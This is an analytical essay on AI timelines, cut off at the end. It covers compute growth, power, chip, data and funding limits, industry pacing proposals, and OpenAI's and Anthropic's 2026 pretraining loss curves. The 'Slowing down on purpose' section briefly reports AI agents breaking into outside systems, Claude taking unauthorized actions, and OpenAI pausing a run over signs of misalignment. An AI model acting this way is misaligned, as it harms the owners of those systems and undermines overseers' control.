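*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the distribution of *T*, which spanned over 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) used the same framework with different inputs and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra had used fixed values instead of ranges for important trends. With ranges, she might have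 seen how much depended on algorithms and given more weight to early dates.

Alexander goes further and argues that correcting the growth rate is nearly enough to repair the forecast. According to him, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. But the recalculation he cites, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), changed the threshold as well. Crox reported the effect of each change on the date of full economic automation:

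| Change to Davidson's model | Date |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and better algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing growth to slow and averaging over several scenarios, Crox arrived at 2030. In his most aggressive scenario, full automation came in 2026, which has not happened, and in his conservative one it came in 2035. The amount of compute needed for full automation mattered at least as much as the growth rate, and his new value for it was largely a guess. He supposed that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure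 was hard to ground in data.

Only the lowest of Cotra's anchors has had a real test. If effective compute grew about twelvefold a year from Crox's starting point, the largest models passed 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of the lifetime anchor, in late 2025. The world economy isn't growing ten times faster than before, so that anchor was probably too low, unless the effects are delayed. At the same rate, the largest models would reach the short-horizon anchor, at 10³² FLOP, in about 2029.

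## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

All of these dates assume that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep multiplying, which requires someone to build it and pay for it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the training compute of milestone AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, which is a fourfold increase each year. For leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates a fivefold increase each year since 2020. The largest training run of known size is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3 about five years earlier, or growth of 4.4 times a year. Companies seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may exist.

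Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the leading runs used 1.69 times as many chips, lasted 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.6 times a year, below the directly measured 4.2 because Epoch lacks one or more of the three figures for some models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

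### The limit on longer runs

A training run can be too long to be worth starting, because a rival who waits can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and that a run is stuck with whatever was available when it began. A run that lasts τ years and has to finish by a given date then achieves

$$\text{effective compute}\;\propto\;\tau\,e^{-g\tau}$$

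which is largest when τ = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35 for the same price, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months.

Leading training runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from five times a year to about 3.6, unless companies added chips faster to compensate. Faster progress in methods shortens the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best run would last less than five months.

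### Power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether growth of four times a year was physically possible until the end of the decade. It would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run, in FLOP |
| --- | --- |
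| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing 27 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average US power output in 2023. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the requirement 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. In 2024 the nearly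 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had connections for a combined 5 gigawatts.

A company doesn't need all of its power in one place, because each site can process its own share of a batch of training text and exchange updates with the others only when the batch is finished. If the sites were linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, the signals for each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, which is fast enough for 240 million updates in 300 days. Paying for the power is also manageable, since Epoch AI expected it to add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. The grid is a harder problem because new transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants had recently been waiting five years for a connection.

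Latency is the most distant limit. Training processes batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the network's layers. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a training run couldn't finish in time even with unlimited chips.

By November 2026, the largest data centres were approaching one gigawatt, and builders could complete a gigawatt site in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI had estimated that 1.5 to 2 million H100s could support a training run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 12 times what Grok 4 used. So existing hardware allows much larger runs than any publicly known.

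A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would reach 20 million in early 2029. Known plans imply slower growth, of about 2.2 times a year, with Meta's Hyperion due to have 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, one site would reach 20 million in the spring of 2030, just early enough to finish a nine-month run before the decade ends. Spreading the run over several sites would allow it to start sooner.

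Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for chips has held up well. It expected growth to be limited by packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by production of high-bandwidth memory. It projected that the number of chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and each chip's speed by 44%, so the total computing power produced would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Supply was still growing in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

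Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold. Even if runs also lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power has to rise by a factor of 1.4 every year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year. It still has some room to rise, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that a company could devote about 80% of its chips to training, but customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies have to choose between training the next model and running the current one for customers.

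### How much text there is

Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute in FLOP is about 0.3*D*², where *D* is the number of training tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore needs about 800 trillion tokens. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. Its low estimate was 100 trillion, and its high estimate, which includes private text, was 3,000 trillion. Training once on 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold each year, training data would double each year and reach 500 trillion tokens around 2029.

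*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. It projected that training sets would reach this size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The 2022 version had projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The date moved partly because carefully filtered web pages worked about as well as books and other curated text. Training sets will reach the limit sooner if companies train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as many now do.

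Pictures and video could add to the stock of training data. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and guessed that each image or second was equivalent to 22 tokens of text, which gives roughly another 400 trillion tokens. The equivalent could be anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody has shown that training on more video improves a model's reasoning. This uncertainty is the main reason the data estimate in the table spans more than three orders of magnitude.

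### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured what repetition is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and in many runs the same text came round several times. They then replaced the *D* in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of data:

$$D'=U+U\,R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

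Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The fitted constant *R*\* is about 15.4 and sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The formula gives these equivalents:

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes' worth of fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Repeating the same text for up to four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, while passes beyond about 40 add almost nothing. A similar formula discounts the parameters of a model that is too large for its supply of unique text. Its constant is only about 5.3, which means extra parameters lose value faster than repeated text. When text is scarce, extra compute is therefore more useful for further passes than for a larger model.

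Four passes over 500 trillion tokens would raise the limit on data from about 8 × 10²⁸ to about 10³⁰ FLOP, well beyond the 2030 target of 2 × 10²⁹. But developers discard most of the web. FineWeb, a public training set, leaves out about 85% of the tokens its makers started with. If 80% goes, 100 trillion tokens remain, and a single pass supports a run of only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching the target would then take about ten passes, and the model would be so large relative to its text that the compute would lower the loss by less than Chinchilla's law predicts. Whether text runs out this decade therefore depends at least as much on the share of the web that is good enough to train on as on the web's size. These estimates also extrapolate Chinchilla's law far beyond the training sets it was fitted to, which were hundreds of times smaller.

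More recent work suggests that the usual way of repeating data is wasteful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on just 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. Adding passes over the data and parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, prevented this, and the best setting was 30 times the standard one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. The full recipe matched what the ordinary one would have achieved with about five times as much text. A single model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the group's size. From fitted curves, the researchers predict that the saving will persist with more data, though 200 million tokens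 is about a hundred-thousandth of a large modern training set.

Another approach changes what the model predicts. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained models to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a passage, so the model has different tokens to predict on each pass. When text was scarce and compute was plentiful, these models outperformed standard ones, which always predict the next token.

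### Text written by models

A company can also have its models write training data. This is most promising where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as in programming, where a developer can run the code and keep only what works. Epoch AI roughly estimated the compute needed for an existing model to write all the pretraining data for a successor with ten times its training compute. The successor would have about 3.2 times as many parameters under Chinchilla's rule. Epoch AI had found that letting a model reason step by step, with ten times the normal compute for running it, improved its answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. If the old model has *N* parameters, writing one token with this reasoning takes 10 × 2*N*, or 20*N*, operations, and training the new model on that token takes 6 × 3.2*N*, or 19*N*. Generating the data would therefore about double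 the compute needed for a run, a delay of about five months if training compute grows fivefold a year.

This calculation assumes that the gain from step-by-step reasoning carries over to the generated text and then to the model trained on it. As of 2024, nobody had shown this at the scale of a leading pretraining run. Models trained too heavily on the output of other models can also degenerate, a problem known as model collapse. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its main estimate for these reasons. If the method works broadly, developers who run short of text could generate more, and the limit would then be compute.

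### Who pays

Training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2 times a year, which is close to the measured rate, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. If budgets stopped rising, only the factor of 1.49 would remain, and a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of less than a year and a half.

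Spending on computing power can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending is quadrupling every year. After four more years at that rate, the annual bill would be $10 trillion, a sixth of the $60 trillion that all the world's workers earn. Investors might pay that much for AI that could do a large part of the world's work, but not for a better chatbot. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that AI this capable would justify spending trillions of dollars. Rapid growth in compute can therefore continue much beyond 2030 only if AI is close to transformative by then.

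Suppose the largest training run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and AGI needs 10³² FLOP, with no help from better methods. The wait after 2030 would be just under four years if compute kept growing fivefold a year, but almost 16 if growth slowed to 1.49 times a year. AGI through scaling is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it, so someone who expects scaling to lead to AGI has reason to expect it either within the 2027–2032 window or much later.

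Revenue has kept up so far. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year might persuade investors to fund much larger training runs. By June 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, according to the trade publication R&D World. The company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and its first operating profit. Some of the revenue came from customers who were using as many tokens as they could for its own sake, a trend that critics thought was already over.

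The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are closer to their financial limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to build more.

Companies can raise a great deal by selling shares, but spending on compute is growing too fast for share sales to fund it for long. Only revenue from customers can sustain the growth. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the largest on record, at about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If Anthropic spent all of it on compute, the money would last two years at the third quarter's rate of spending, and just under one year if spending kept quadrupling.

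Voter opposition is a newer obstacle. In the same month, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures counted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Local votes can block sites, but companies can build elsewhere and spread a training run over several places, so the votes probably delay new capacity more than they reduce it. Known plans reach 20 million H100-equivalents only in 2030, however, so a delay of a few months could push the largest projected run into the next decade.

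*What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. The 2026 figures for chips and construction are consistent with that. Funding looks less secure, because it depends on revenue growing several-fold every year.

### Slowing down on purpose

Epoch AI's constraints don't account for the possibility that companies able to train a larger model might decide to wait. This looked unlikely for most of 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety controls. Then, over the summer, several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems. By late August OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement-learning run while it studied signs of misalignment, according to *Will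 Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

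In November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

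A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. Even if the delay was real, it is short. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 20% in six weeks. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may be a substantial commercial sacrifice. But it barely slows scaling unless other companies repeatedly do the same.

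A lasting slowdown would need a quantity that companies could agree to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss. Each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models to a certain standard. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay above the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable.

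Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how companies use their chips instead. In their example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This should be easier to accept than leaving chips idle, because the chips still earn money. If training runs shrank in the same proportion, their compute would fall by a factor of 3.3, equal to about nine months of growth at the recent rate. After that, the runs would grow again as fast as the supply of chips, unless companies kept lowering the share of compute used for this research.

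## How much of the gain since 2022 came from compute and how much from better methods

A model's loss falls when its developer uses more compute or better methods. The projection Kirk and Krueger reported relied on more compute. Effective compute puts both on one scale by counting a better method as extra FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 25 times as much. If methods improved threefold a year in between, they contributed a further factor of 13, so effective compute rose about 320-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 56% of that gain and methods for 44%, though the threefold rate is the least certain number in this calculation.

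### How researchers estimate progress in methods

The rate comes largely from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected over 200 evaluations of language models for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. The evaluations ran from 2012 to 2023 and used two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Because the models differed in size, training data and date, the team fitted a scaling law with time built into it. In essence, it is the Chinchilla formula with two growth rates added:

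$$L=E+\frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since a chosen start date. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has, and *g* and *h* set how fast these extra amounts grow. In the formula, any difference in loss between two models with the same size and the same amount of training text comes from the years between them.

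Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that range, compute's share of the gain from GPT-4 to Grok 4 could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Over the period Ho and colleagues studied, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

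The formula treats everything that improves with time as one factor, including cleaner training text. It covers only pretraining. It also assumes that a better method helps models of every size equally, which turned out to be badly wrong for at least one important method.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced these gains. They took Ho's results to mean that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important inventions from those years in small models, and these accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other studies, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

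They accounted for much of the gain by training models at a range of scales. As compute grew, loss fell along a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. Most of the other inventions they tested barely changed the slope, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues saw in 2017. Extrapolating the two lines to large scales brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

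A small difference in slope can matter a great deal. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵ with an old method and *C*⁻⁰·¹⁸ with a new one, and that the two are equally good at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To match the new method at a larger budget *C*, the old one needs

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{0.2}$$

times as much compute. The new method is therefore worth a factor of 2.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10 at 10²³ and 40 at 10²⁶. A researcher who tested it only on small models would have little reason to be excited, and a company that kept scaling up would see its value grow for years after the invention.

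The split between compute and methods therefore depends partly on the amount of compute at which the methods are compared. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company concludes that its methods improved by a factor of 3.3. But if it had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, an improvement by a factor of 2.5.

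The company is ten times better off than in 2025 whether it counts compute or methods first, but the order changes how much of the gain is credited to each. Both calculations are valid. If it counts the extra compute first, compute gets credit for a factor of 3 and methods for 3.3, which makes compute's share of the gain 48%. If it counts the methods first, they get credit for a factor of 2.5 and compute for 4, which makes compute's share 60%.

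Davidson is concerned with whether AI that automates AI research could set off runaway progress without more chips. Gains that depend on growing compute would then shrink, so ordinary measurements of progress make runaway progress look too likely. He thinks this bias is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. He is guessing about company practice and asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. The bias is larger in studies that cover a decade, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, because training compute grew enormously over that period.

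### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate progress from published models and benchmark scores. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor. The higher the probability a model gives the right token, the fewer bits a program needs to store it, so better prediction means better compression. He argues that most other techniques in AI make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces.

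The losses are averages over a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had held out of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives several of the values:

| Model | Year | Loss, in nats per token | Equivalent to guessing among |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 tokens |
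| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 tokens |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 tokens |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 tokens |

These losses are much lower than those of GPT-3 and Chinchilla because code is more repetitive than ordinary writing. GPT-3.5 would compress OpenAI's code to 1.43 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra would compress it to 1.10.

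Pachocki pairs levels of loss with abilities that models had when they reached them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says the improvements in loss came alongside advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The pairing was made after the fact, so forecasters can't use it to predict what a model could do at a loss of 0.65.

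*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. This fits poorly with the projection, which relied on pretraining for most of the progress, although o3 and its successors did improve greatly through reinforcement learning.

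Pretraining research could have continued while loss stayed flat, however, because developers can use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of better. GPT-4o, for example, had slightly lower loss than GPT-4 and cost customers much less. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effects of scale and methods far better than anything now public.

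### The sudden fall in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of his data titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Ajeya Cotra, who had made the Bio Anchors forecast, contributed to it. Cotra and Denain (2026) left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that met at February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

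The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The record covers only 13 base models, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss also fell unevenly during the slow period. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a long plateau followed. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both the plateau and the later drop, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year.

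Even so, standard scaling laws predict that steady exponential growth in compute will reduce loss by less each year, not that progress will speed up. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a fivefold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. If compute grew fivefold each year, a model that starts 0.40 above the floor would improve by 0.10 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.056 in the third.

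The formula also shows how much extra growth a speed-up requires. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt}=\alpha\,(L-E)\,\ln g$$

where α is now the exponent for compute. The loss itself is the same just before and just after the break, so a sevenfold faster fall needs a sevenfold increase in ln *g*, which means raising *g* to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, as five times more compute and three times better methods would imply, it would have had to start growing 170-million-fold. Nobody could do that.

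But if the effective compute of OpenAI's base models had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, growth would have had to speed up to 17-fold a year, which is close to the normal pace for the industry. METR's range of four to ten gives 5-fold to 58-fold. The starting value of 1.5 is an assumption, chosen because the loss barely moved after GPT-4, and the formula may not describe OpenAI's code well. Still, the calculation suggests that the plateau needs explaining at least as much as the fall does.

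In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used chips it had not been able to exploit before. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more large run between the two models.

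gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well, and it needs no new kind of progress. It also makes a prediction: once the backlog runs out, loss should go back to falling slowly. The unreleased model's loss, 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, gives no sign of that yet. Pachocki expects something quite different. By Lorica's account, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

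AI may already be speeding up this research, but the public evidence is limited. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

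Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small. The small sample matters less for comparing models, because OpenAI scored them all on the same code. If that code is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, and most of the error cancels out.

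The choice of text is a more serious problem. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall without an equal improvement in anything else. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of web text and code had already shown how much that choice can matter.

Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token.

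If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. The loss would then have fallen by 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, where the uncorrected figures are flat. Spread over the years before the break, the correction would add about 0.014 a year to the early decline, and the acceleration would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made progress in the earlier years look slower than it was.

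### No matching jump in measured ability

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, nor METR's own index shows a sudden acceleration in early 2026, though one might expect it if base models had suddenly begun improving several times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers proposed in December. Test scores also depend on how well a model uses a long answer, for instance by working through a problem in steps. If that skill improved quickly while the base models stood still, and more slowly once they began improving again, test scores could rise at a steady rate throughout. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

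The rise in test scores did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined accelerated around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The exception was based on results from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by company and finds that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

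People have attributed Anthropic's later speed-up to AI coding agents that help with research. OpenAI's speed-up from reasoning came when agents were still too weak to help much, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same speed-up a year later. Either way, neither company's scores began rising faster at the same time as OpenAI's loss began falling faster. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining improved in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole began improving faster.

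### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published the corresponding losses for Anthropic's models. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

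Anthropic used different text, so its numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, but the shapes of the curves are more informative. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. This comparison overstates the recent rate, because the dates for the released models are release dates and Anthropic had presumably finished those models some time before.

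According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The less clear change at Anthropic favours gw's explanation, because we would expect a general breakthrough in pretraining, or AI-assisted research at every leading company, to produce an equally clear break there. Two companies are too few to rule out the other explanations, especially when they measure loss on different text.

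Gains in ability aren't proportional to drops in loss at Anthropic either. Fable 5.1's loss was 0.002 lower than Fable 5's, and it scored 4.7 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The unreleased November model's loss was 0.012 lower than that of Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model. That drop was six times as large, but the November model scored only 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2.

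### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

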